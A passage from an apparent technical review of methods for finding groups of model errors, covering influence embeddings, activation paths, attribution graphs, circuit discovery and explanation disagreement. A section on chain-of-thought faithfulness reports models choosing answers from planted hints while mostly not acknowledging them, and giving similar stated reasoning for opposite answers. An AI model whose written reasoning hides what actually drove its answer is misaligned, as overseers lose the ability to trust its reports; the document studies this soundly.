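To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a known weak slice. They created the weakness by making a subclass rare in the training data, making the label correlate with something else, or giving a subclass more wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The settings later became part of a benchmark called dcbench.

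On natural images with a planted correlation, the much simpler method of grouping examples by true label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model. This is a useful baseline because a model that relies on a shortcut tends to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, uses the classifier's own internal representation of each picture instead of CLIP's. It compresses this representation to two dimensions and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then fits a mixture model to group the pictures and ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

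Plumb and colleagues tested PlaneSpot on SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial pictures in which a model has to detect squares. They gave the model "blindspots" by mislabelling certain training pictures, such as all those with both a square and a circle. A group belongs to a blindspot if at least 80% of the group's pictures come from that blindspot. A blindspot counts as found if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its pictures. PlaneSpot found 88% of the blindspots, compared with 64% for Domino. Only 2% of PlaneSpot's groups belonged to no blindspot.

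Merging several blindspots into one group accounted for much of what all the tested methods missed. The model got almost every picture in each blindspot wrong, so merged groups also had low accuracy. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a group is coherent. The methods also did worse when a model had more blindspots. On real photographs, PlaneSpot found only 48% of blindspots, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 50%.

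### From the influence of one training example to a slice

InfEmbed, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, groups test examples by the training examples that affected them. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if developers removed one training example and retrained the model. (The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is.) As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, actually retraining the model without each example usually takes too much computing. The estimate is

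I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where z′ is the training example and z is the test example. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss on an example changes as the model's parameters change, and H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. If the influence is positive, removing z′ would increase the loss on z, so z′ helps the model with z. If it is negative, z′ does harm.

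The influences of all the training examples on z form a vector, which Wang and colleagues use as the explanation of the prediction. It can separate errors that have the same attributions. Applicants D, E and F from the first section each had +0.40 from credit history, and all three repaid. Suppose D and E had missed payments while F had hardly any credit history, and the bank trained its model on just four past loans:

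| Applicant | Loan 1 | Loan 2 | Loan 3 | Loan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −5 | −4 | 0 | +1 |
| E | −4 | −5 | 0 | +1 |
| F | 0 | +1 | −5 | −4 |

The squared distance between D and E is 2, while F is at a squared distance of about 100 from each. Loans 1 and 2 harmed the predictions for D and E, and loans 3 and 4 harmed the prediction for F. Clustering the attributions would group all three applicants, but the bank would have to examine different records to fix F's error.

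A real explanation of this kind has one entry for every training example, which could mean millions of entries. Wang and colleagues compress it by approximating the inverse Hessian as Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where λ is a small diagonal matrix. Each example then gets an influence embedding,

μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z),

which usually has 100 numbers in their experiments. The influence of a training example on a test example is simply the dot product of their embeddings, μ(z′) · μ(z). They also prove that

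‖E(a) − E(b)‖² ≤ C ‖μ(a) − μ(b)‖²,

where E is the full vector of influences and C is the same for every pair of test examples. Two test examples with nearly the same embedding must therefore have similar explanations. The reverse doesn't always hold, so clustering the embeddings can split a group that shares an explanation.

InfEmbed then runs k-means on the embeddings of the test examples. Nothing in this step looks for low accuracy, but errors tend to end up together because the gradients depend on the true labels. If only the network's last layer is considered, the similarity of two examples is

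(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′,

where y is the true label, p is the predicted probabilities and x is the last-layer representation. Suppose the bank's model gives two applicants who repaid a 70% chance of default. For each, y − p is −0.7 for default and +0.7 for repayment, so the first factor is 0.98. If one of them is instead compared with an applicant who repaid after the model had predicted a 5% chance of default, the factor is only 0.07. Mistakes in opposite directions give a negative factor.

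Wang and colleagues note that clustering heatmaps, as SpRAy does, isn't guaranteed to produce a cluster with low accuracy, because attributions don't depend on the true label.

Users may not know how many slices to ask for, so a version called InfEmbed-Rule lets them set a maximum accuracy and a minimum size:

1. If a group is small enough in accuracy terms, meaning at or below the maximum, and has enough members, return it as a slice.
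2. If it has too few members, discard it.
3. Otherwise, divide it into a few clusters (usually three) with k-means and repeat the procedure on each one.

This saves users from reading every cluster, but a search through many groups can also find some with low accuracy by chance.

InfEmbed searches for the cause of a slice's errors by adding up its members' embeddings and finding the training examples whose dot product with the total is most negative. Wang and colleagues call these examples the slice's opponents. For a slice containing D and E, the four training loans have total influences of −9, −9, 0 and +2, so loans 1 and 2 are the opponents.

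### How well InfEmbed finds planted errors

Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on dcbench's 1,235 trained models. They used precision-at-10, which is the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the planted one. Each cell gives Domino's precision and then InfEmbed's:

| Data | Rare subclass | Correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.40, 0.65 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.67 |
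| Medical images | 0.39, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.62 | 0.58, 0.73 |
| Medical time series | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.81 |

InfEmbed was better in eight of the nine comparisons, with its largest gain on rare subclasses of natural images. However, the benchmark scores only the discovered slice that best matches the planted one, and someone debugging a real model wouldn't know which slice that was. Wang and colleagues also report that InfEmbed's slices were more coherent, but this is weak evidence because they measured coherence with the same quantity that InfEmbed's k-means step minimises.

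The results on SpotCheck are less clear. InfEmbed found 91% of the blindspots and PlaneSpot found 85%, but the stated error on InfEmbed's figure was 9 percentage points, more than the difference between the two. More of the slices InfEmbed returned were false discoveries (15% against 7%). The comparison used only part of the benchmark, with four features that varied, which may be why PlaneSpot's figures differ from the original ones.

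The ranking of methods also depends on the benchmark. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran PlaneSpot and Domino on dcbench. For rare subclasses, PlaneSpot's precision-at-10 was 18% and Domino's was 53%, reversing their order on SpotCheck. CLIP may suit photographs better than artificial shapes, as Plumb and colleagues suggest, but that can't fully explain the reversal, because PlaneSpot also found more blindspots than Domino when they tested both on photographs.

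Yu and colleagues proposed a measure of coherence for comparing slices in ordinary data, where none have been planted. They link each example to its nearest neighbours and count the average number of links per member that stay inside the slice. Their method, which searches for a slice with both a high loss and many internal links, reached 61% on rare subclasses. Because the coherence measure is based on similarity, it would give a low score to a slice of very different examples that the model got wrong for the same reason.

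### Snakes, clocks and business news

InfEmbed found a slice of this kind in ImageNet. Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed-Rule to a standard network with about 69% accuracy, looking for slices with at least 25 pictures and at most 40% accuracy. It returned 25 slices containing 954 pictures, with an overall accuracy of 34.9%.

Some slices were easy to understand. In one, the network often mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, and the strongest opponents were pictures of horned vipers. Another consisted mostly of vine snakes and analogue clocks, a combination few people would have thought to check. Its four strongest opponents all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake.

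The clock hands are a plausible cause, but the evidence for them is indirect. For convenience, Wang and colleagues treated the test pictures as training pictures when searching for opponents, so the network had not learned from the pictures they found. Painting out the clock hands and checking whether the errors changed would be a stronger test, as it was for the source tag in the horse pictures.

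A second case study used AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. The model classified 93% of the test articles correctly and made 475 errors. InfEmbed found nine slices with very low accuracy, which together contained 92% of the errors. In one slice, the model classified 45 business articles as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Most of the 139 articles in another slice were labelled "science and technology", but the model classified them as business. Many were about the earnings or products of technology companies, so the model's answers were arguably as good as the labels. Changing the model to match those labels could make it worse.

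A simple table of labels and predictions would have led to nearly the same articles as these slices. Business articles classified as world news made up 10.3% of the errors, or about 49 articles, and the slice contained 45. Science articles classified as business made up 30%, or about 142. InfEmbed is more useful where it divides one type of mistake by cause or, as with the snakes and clocks, connects different types.

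### Tracing errors to a planted signal

Wang and colleagues also tested whether opponents could reveal a known shortcut. They trained a model to sort X-rays of children's hands from a bone-age data set into five age groups. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from the mid-puberty group and left the test X-rays unchanged. The model could learn to recognise this group by the added signal, and would then perform poorly when the signal was missing.

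For each of the three signals, InfEmbed-Rule returned two slices, and the less accurate one consisted mostly of mid-puberty X-rays. About 80% of that slice's top 50 opponents, the training examples that most harmed the model's predictions on it, were X-rays with the signal. Training examples normally help a model recognise other members of their class, so this harm suggests that the signal may have been responsible. But every mid-puberty training X-ray had the signal, so the 80% only measures how many opponents were labelled mid-puberty. It can't separate harm caused by the signal from harm caused by something else about those X-rays.

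The test was also easier than a real investigation because the researchers knew what they had planted. Someone who didn't know would have to look through the opponents and notice what they had in common, which might be easy if it were a tag but difficult if it were a slight blur.

### What happens when influences are added up

Developers choose a slice's opponents by adding up each training example's influence on the slice's members. They might also add up the influences of several opponents to estimate the benefit of removing them all. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this second sum can be wrong because nearly identical training examples have overlapping effects, so removing ten of them usually helps less than ten times as much as removing one.

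Their correction adds a term for each pair of examples. If u is the total of the members' individual effects on the parameters, the estimated change in the loss f from removing the group is

(1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u,

where N is the number of training examples and H_f is the Hessian of f. The first term is the ordinary sum. Suppose each of ten near-identical opponents would reduce the loss by 0.010 according to that sum, and the correction is 0.0004 for every ordered pair, including each example paired with itself. The ordinary estimate is a reduction of 0.10. The correction for 100 pairs is 0.04, which leaves a reduction of 0.06. In tests on six combinations of data and model, the corrected estimates ranked groups much more like actual retraining did.

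Summing influences can also hide effects that cancel out. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) found that existing influence measures could detect wrong labels scattered evenly through a class but not anomalies that formed clusters. It recommends adding up positive and negative influences separately.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for groups of training examples. A group's total influence can be near zero because every member has little effect or because large effects cancel. Influences of 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 have the same total as influences of 5, 5, −5 and −5. The paper measures variation within a group as half the variance of its members' influences, which is 0.005 for the first group and 12.5 for the second. Groups with more variation tended to have less accurate estimates.

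They then split each group of training examples into two clusters, so that the examples within each cluster had similar effects. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, they calculated how each cluster affected the loss on each of the ten digits. Across 100 groups, the median cosine similarity between the two clusters' effects was −0.03, so the clusters usually had quite different effects. Giving each cluster its own weight also improved the estimates. For a model that distinguished dogs from fish, the median R² rose from 0.891 with a single weight for the whole group to 0.945 with separate weights.

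These groups were random samples of training data, so they don't show how much variation a carefully chosen group would have. Choi and colleagues also judged the estimates against a modified form of retraining that keeps the model close to its original outputs and parameters. They note that earlier studies of neural networks found large gaps between influence estimates and the results of ordinary retraining. InfEmbed uses such estimates to define a shared cause.

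The same kind of cancellation could affect the search for a slice's opponents. A training example that badly harms half of a slice and helps the other half could have a total influence near zero and be left off the list. InfEmbed reduces this risk by grouping test examples with similar influences, but influences may still vary somewhat within a large slice.

### Finding the responsible feature

Wang and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. InfEmbed can find an error only if the test data contain examples of it. If a hospital tests its model only on patients with chest drains, no way of grouping them will reveal the failures on patients without drains. The opponents are also whole training examples, so a person still has to work out which feature is responsible. In a small study of 107 chest X-rays, they found that people without training in radiology might not see any difference between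 the clusters, so they had to use the patients' recorded diagnoses to compare them.

People can also help earlier by confirming which errors belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 wrongly answering that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. An algorithm could look for similar questions, such as whether Paris is north or south of Ulaanbaatar, and ask a person whether the mistakes match. In a test on online comments, a classifier learned to recognise one predefined group with 85.8% accuracy from 250 labels, about 2% of those available. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness. Because the groups were already defined, the test doesn't show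 that the approach would find an unknown cause.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) groups the failures of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, by written diagnoses. Each diagnosis can include the failure's cause, what triggered it and what would have corrected it. The method compares embeddings of these texts, and a language model judges whether pairs of failures have the same mechanism. This can separate failures that have similar outcomes but different causes, though the groups can only be as good as the diagnoses. The method doesn't trace failures to training data.

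*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gets the names of features from the model itself. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers and clusters the errors by the model's predictions of those concepts.

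One test used pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matched the type of bird. The model correctly classified about 80% of land birds shown against water, so a water background alone doesn't explain why it mistook others for water birds. CB-SLICE linked the errors in one slice to wrong predictions of the concept "medium size". About 94% of the birds labelled as medium-sized were water birds, so an error about size could easily change the model's answer, especially when the background was water.

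In other slices, the model predicted all the important concepts correctly but still gave the wrong label. This usually happened when the training data had few examples of a combination of concepts, such as men with blond hair in a data set of faces. Developers could respond to these errors by collecting more examples of that combination, and to the errors about size by improving how well the model recognizes that concept. The method needs accurate concept labels and a model built around concepts, and it can't identify a cause that is missing from the list.

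## Grouping decisions by the model's internal computation

Few developers build models around a list of named concepts. In most deep networks, any concepts that matter are encoded in thousands of internal numbers, and attributions to the input may not reveal them. Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", and an attribution method attributes the answer to "capital", "state" and "Dallas". The concept connecting Dallas to Austin is Texas, which the question doesn't mention. If someone else asks about Houston, the two attribution vectors differ in their most important column even though the reason is the same.

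The same word can also play different roles in different sentences. In "Anna and Tom reached the station, and Tom handed the ticket to", the next word should be "Anna", and the second "Tom" is a clue that Tom is the wrong answer. If Anna hands over the ticket instead, "Tom" is the right answer. An attribution matrix with one column for "Tom" would mix these roles. Using a column for each position in the sentence wouldn't work either, because one extra word would shift everything after it, much as a handwritten stroke can move to different pixels.

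Some researchers therefore describe decisions by what happens inside the model and group them on that basis.

### Paths through clusters of activations

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, describe an image classifier's decision by the cluster of activations it falls into at each layer:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record the activations at several layers.
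2. Run k-means separately on each layer's activations.
3. For a new picture, find the nearest cluster centre at each layer and list the cluster numbers in order, such as 2→5→1.

Pictures with the same path form a group. To test the method on a known shortcut, they trained a small network to tell cats from dogs. In 90% of the pictures, cats had a red patch and dogs had a blue one. Accuracy was 96.5% on similar test pictures but only 54% when the patch colours were random. Nearly all of 10,000 pictures followed one of three paths:

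| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 52 | 4,526 | Almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

The 52 cats on the first path are the most informative. Only two pictures on that path had a patch that wasn't blue, so at least 50 of these cats had blue patches, and their activations resembled those of dogs.

To measure how much of a hair-colour classifier's behaviour the paths captured, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a random forest to predict the classifier's output from the path alone. The forest predicted this output correctly 81% of the time with five clusters in the network's final layer and about 90% with 15. They call this measure faithfulness, but it measures fidelity.

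Two of the paths to "blond" differed only at the first clustered layer. One path contained mostly images of people with darker blond hair against warm backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people whom the network had mistaken for blond. The background colour may have caused these errors, and changing the backgrounds would test this.

Small changes to an input can change its group. On pictures that had been slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled, the network was still right about 90% of the time, but only 77% of the cluster assignments stayed the same. There can also be too many groups to examine. A large network trained on ImageNet produced 28,712 different paths, and the 1,000 most common covered only 47% of the pictures.

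### Prototypes of the concepts a network used

A concept can be active inside a network without affecting its answer. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues therefore group decisions by relevance instead of activation in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023). They stop layer-wise relevance propagation at an intermediate layer to get a relevance score for each unit there. They treat each unit as a concept and work out what it represents from the pictures in which it was most relevant.

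For each class, they then fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the relevance vectors:

p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ),

where ν is the list of concept relevances for one decision and λᵢ is the weight of component i. Each centre μᵢ is a prototype, meaning a typical way of reaching that class, and the covariance Σᵢ describes how decisions vary around it. The difference ν − μᵢ shows which concepts a particular decision used more or less than usual. Suppose the flamingo prototype has relevances of 0.4 for feathers, 0.4 for red and 0.1 for water. A picture with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 relies on feathers as usual, but less on red and more on water.

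In one test, Dreyer and colleagues made one prototype for each of eight similar animal classes and assigned each new picture to the class with the nearest prototype. For the network VGG16, this classified 56% of the pictures correctly using relevance vectors, but at most 28% using activations. This is good evidence that relevance separates classes better than activations do, though the test didn't check whether prototypes find different strategies within one class.

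For example, the main prototype for the class "carton" relied on the Chinese watermark that heatmap clustering had also found. Dreyer and colleagues also found a group of training pictures of cats sitting in cartons, where the network used the cats as evidence for "carton". Since a cat can be anywhere in a picture, comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel might well miss this group.

The cats got their own prototype only when the researchers allowed more prototypes per class. But prototypes become less stable as their number increases, and covariance estimates are unreliable when a group has few pictures. Rare strategies are therefore the hardest to describe well. Checking only the unusual decisions would also be a mistake, because relying on the watermark was normal for cartons and those decisions would not have stood out.

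### An attribution graph for one prompt

Treating each unit as a concept works poorly in language models, where one unit often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the units with internal features that are easier to interpret. They explain the model's next word for one prompt with an attribution graph, which they make as follows:

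1. Train a "cross-layer transcoder", a second network that imitates the model's multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a language model that process each position in the text separately. Only a few of the transcoder's features are active at once, and people work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it.
2. For the chosen prompt, replace the perceptrons with these features and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Freeze the model's attention, which moves information between positions.
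3. Draw a graph that links the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. The strength of a link is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection.
4. Remove the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Combine features with related meanings into "supernodes", then suppress or boost them in the original model to check that its output changes as expected.

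For example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, separate routes led from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for the first letter of each word, and these led to features that promote "DAG".

According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the graphs only partly reveal the model's steps. Without the error terms, the best replacement for the smaller of the two models studied chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but the original model may still use a different mechanism from the replacement.

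Freezing attention also leaves out part of the explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

Graphs for different prompts are hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Each feature may represent a more specific reason to say "during". An analyst who compared the graphs feature by feature might therefore conclude that similar decisions had little in common.

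### Combining graphs from many prompts

One approach is to keep the fact fixed and vary the wording. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) adds up each feature's scores over all positions in a prompt, so it doesn't matter if a word has moved. It then combines the feature's totals Φ(p) over m prompts with a power mean:

( (1/m) Σₚ Φ(p)^ρ )^(1/ρ).

If one feature scores 1 on each of four wordings and another scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the rest, both average 1. With ρ = ½, their combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the feature that recurs ranks higher. With ρ = 2, the scores are 1 and 2, so the feature that is strong on one wording ranks higher. The method discards features that change in opposite directions under different wordings, so it could miss a real difference between two groups of prompts.

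Another approach merges features that have the same function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each feature by the words that activate it and the next words it promotes. They combine two features' similarities on these descriptions, a and c, as 2ac/(a + c), with negative values set to zero. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.18, so two features must match on both descriptions to count as similar. They average this score over the prompts where both features appear, then apply spectral clustering. With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the feature pairs within a cluster had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for k-means.

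*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead uses extra test prompts to decide which features belong together. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give a language model descriptions of the features and ask it to group them. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph, while annotating a full graph by hand can take a researcher one or two hours.

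They tried this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In 97 of them, the language model found a supernode for the missing step, such as Texas. Suppressing this supernode made the correct answer less likely and boosting it made it more likely, which is good evidence that the model used it. An analyst could then give the Dallas and Houston questions the same column, "Texas", and compare them directly.

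Patel and colleagues also annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia and had a language model choose ten for people to read. Two were interesting, including one in which a sentence about a highway continued with "North Fork" and river features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture what earlier research had found. The method is an easy way to look for ideas, but its groups may miss important differences.

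### Grouping prompts by mechanism

Merging features makes graphs easier to compare but doesn't determine which prompts belong together. Researchers often assume that all examples of a task belong together. To find a "circuit", a small part of the model that is enough to perform the task, they average each internal connection's attribution over many examples and keep the strongest connections.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show what this average can hide. They measure how well a circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full model G by

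(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer and ∅ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. They found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for addition and for remembering which object is in which box:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
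| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for the mixture does well on both tasks, so its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms. But only 28% of its connections appear in both single-task circuits. Another 15% appear only in the addition circuit, and 55% appear only in the box circuit.

A single task can also involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did.

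They then clustered individual examples by the attributions of their connections, using PCA and k-means. For the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant, between 87% and 100% of examples were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits found from these clusters clearly separated the variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. They also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which an analyst wouldn't normally know. Clustering looks useful when mechanisms differ sharply, but there is little evidence that it finds subtler differences.

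*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. The method explains why the model attends to particular words, which attribution graphs do not explain. The researchers used sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their combined connections found in only one of them.

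For GPT-2, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names. For Pythia, another small language model, they formed more clusters, which corresponded to the prompts' wording. The right groups depended on the model, so an analyst couldn't have chosen them by looking at the prompts alone.

The two GPT-2 groups used many of the same components. One attention head, a part of the model that moves information between words, helped produce the answer in both. When the correct name came second, the head responded to a signal for the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, the head relied on more general signals about sentence structure. Grouping by components alone could miss this difference. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

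### Finding faulty reasoning steps

Analysts can also compare the overall shape of attribution graphs without matching their features. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* for the steps in Llama 3.1 8B's chains of thought, the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

For each step, they built a graph and recorded properties such as the number of active features, how active they were and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a random incorrect step a higher error score than a random correct one, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

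The tasks were logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems written in words:

| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

The graphs contain useful information about errors, but it mostly doesn't transfer to other tasks. In two cases, the transferred classifier did worse than guessing. Incorrect reasoning steps therefore don't form a single group with a common pattern. Even within one task, incorrect steps were mixed in with correct ones when Zhao and colleagues plotted them with PCA, so clustering without labels probably wouldn't have isolated them. To catch 95% of the errors, the classifier would also have to flag 37% of the correct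 arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps.

The graph did help explain individual errors. When solving 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. Zhao and colleagues found a highly active feature associated with multiplication and switched it off. The model then added first and got the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by boosting a feature that wasn't active enough. These edits are strong evidence of what caused these two errors, but not of what causes every error with a similar graph.

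*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that answers questions about pictures. It reports average differences between the graphs of 50 correct answers and 100 made-up ones, but these differences may not be enough to reliably identify a particular made-up answer.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report better transfer in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They translate the model's internal states into words at each point in its reasoning and train a classifier on the result. They report that the method generalises to other data sets and types of model. It detects unfaithful reasoning instead of incorrect steps, and the patterns of unfaithful reasoning may be more alike across tasks.

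### Grouping what models write

Tracing a whole transcript is often impractical, and it is impossible without access to the model's internals. Outsiders can group the text instead. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run each text through a separate "reader" model. A sparse autoencoder, a network similar to a transcoder, converts the reader's activations into about 65,000 features, most of which have a short description. The text's embedding records the strongest activation of each feature.

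One way to cluster texts is to record only whether each feature is present, then measure the similarity of two texts as the number of features present in both divided by the number present in either. An analyst can first remove all features except those about a chosen property, such as tone or style of reasoning. This is convenient, but the same texts can form different groups depending on which features the analyst keeps.

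The common alternative is to ask a language model to describe differences between pairs of responses, then summarise or cluster its descriptions. Jiang and colleagues found that this cost two to eight times as much as using the autoencoder. The language model tended to pick out broad qualities, such as "flawed reasoning", while the autoencoder found narrower ones, such as asking a clarifying question. Using the autoencoder, they found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other models.

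The autoencoder was also more reliable at finding rare patterns. When the researchers hid ten texts with planted patterns among 990 others, the autoencoder found the patterns. A language model asked to find unexpected correlations sometimes missed them, depending on the order of the texts.

Groups of this kind show what the reader model detects in the text, not how the original model produced it. Two transcripts that both contain a clarifying question would look alike even if one model asked because it was unsure what the user meant and the other had learned to ask whenever a prompt had a certain format. Jiang and colleagues found a similar habit in Tülu 3, an openly released model, which had learned to write "I hope it is correct" in response to maths prompts in a particular format.

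### Similar stated reasons, different computation

The reasons stated in a model's chain of thought can be wrong or incomplete, so grouping decisions by them can be misleading, even though it looks easier because the reasons are already written down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted an answer into the prompt as a hint. Models usually chose that answer and justified it, though they would often have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

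Suppose a hint determines 100 of a model's answers and the model mentions it in 25. An analyst who groups answers by their stated reasons will find those 25 and place the other 75 among answers the model seems to have reached without the hint. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models, but also that faithfulness depends on the task and how the reasoning is structured.

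A model can give similar reasoning for opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares cases where a model answered the same question differently under two conditions. It removes the statements about what the answer was based on, then measures how similar the remaining reasoning is. The similarity was 0.784, or 96% of the similarity for pairs with the same answer. Clustering these texts would probably group many opposite decisions together. GPT-4o was an exception, as its reasoning changed when its answer changed.

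Models can also make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it without writing the correction down, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* points out. The final answer then can't have come from the written steps alone. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether the written steps matter by inserting errors into them and examining what the model writes next. If the model still reaches the same answer, the written steps are a poor basis for grouping its decisions.

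## Testing whether a group reflects a shared reason

Suppose the invented bank clusters its refusals and finds a group of 25 that all depended mostly on credit history. Seven of the 25 (28%) were mistakes, compared with 10% of refusals overall. The model may have a problem with credit history, but clustering algorithms return groups even when there are none to find, and a bank that checks enough groups will probably find one with many errors by luck. The bank can test whether the group is real and whether its error rate is higher than chance would explain, given the number of groups checked. It can also check whether a second explanation method groups the same applicants together, and whether changing their credit history changes the model's output.

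### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods often give different accounts of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into this. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output. They saw a disagreement when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

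Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If SHAP's top three for an applicant are debt, credit history and income, and LIME's are debt, income and postcode, feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same position, so here it is 1/3. Explanations often disagreed across the four data sets and six explanation methods they tested. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

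To test a group, an analyst can explain every decision again with a second method, cluster the new attribution matrix and see which clusters the group's members fall into. *MOUNTAINEER* (Solunke, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for such comparisons. It divides decisions into overlapping ranges of predicted probability, clusters the explanations within each range, and links clusters that share decisions. The analyst can view the networks for two methods side by side. If LIME puts the bank's 25 applicants in one cluster and SHAP spreads them over four, the methods give conflicting results for those applicants, and the analyst can look up what kind of people they are. The number of ranges and the amount of overlap affect the networks, so the tool chooses settings that give stable results.

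The two methods may be measuring different things, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the group is false. In the earlier example where a second feature reversed the effect of x₁, two points had identical SHAP values even though raising x₁ would have moved their outputs in opposite directions. LIME, which estimates the effect of small changes, would put these points in separate groups, and both groupings would be correct.

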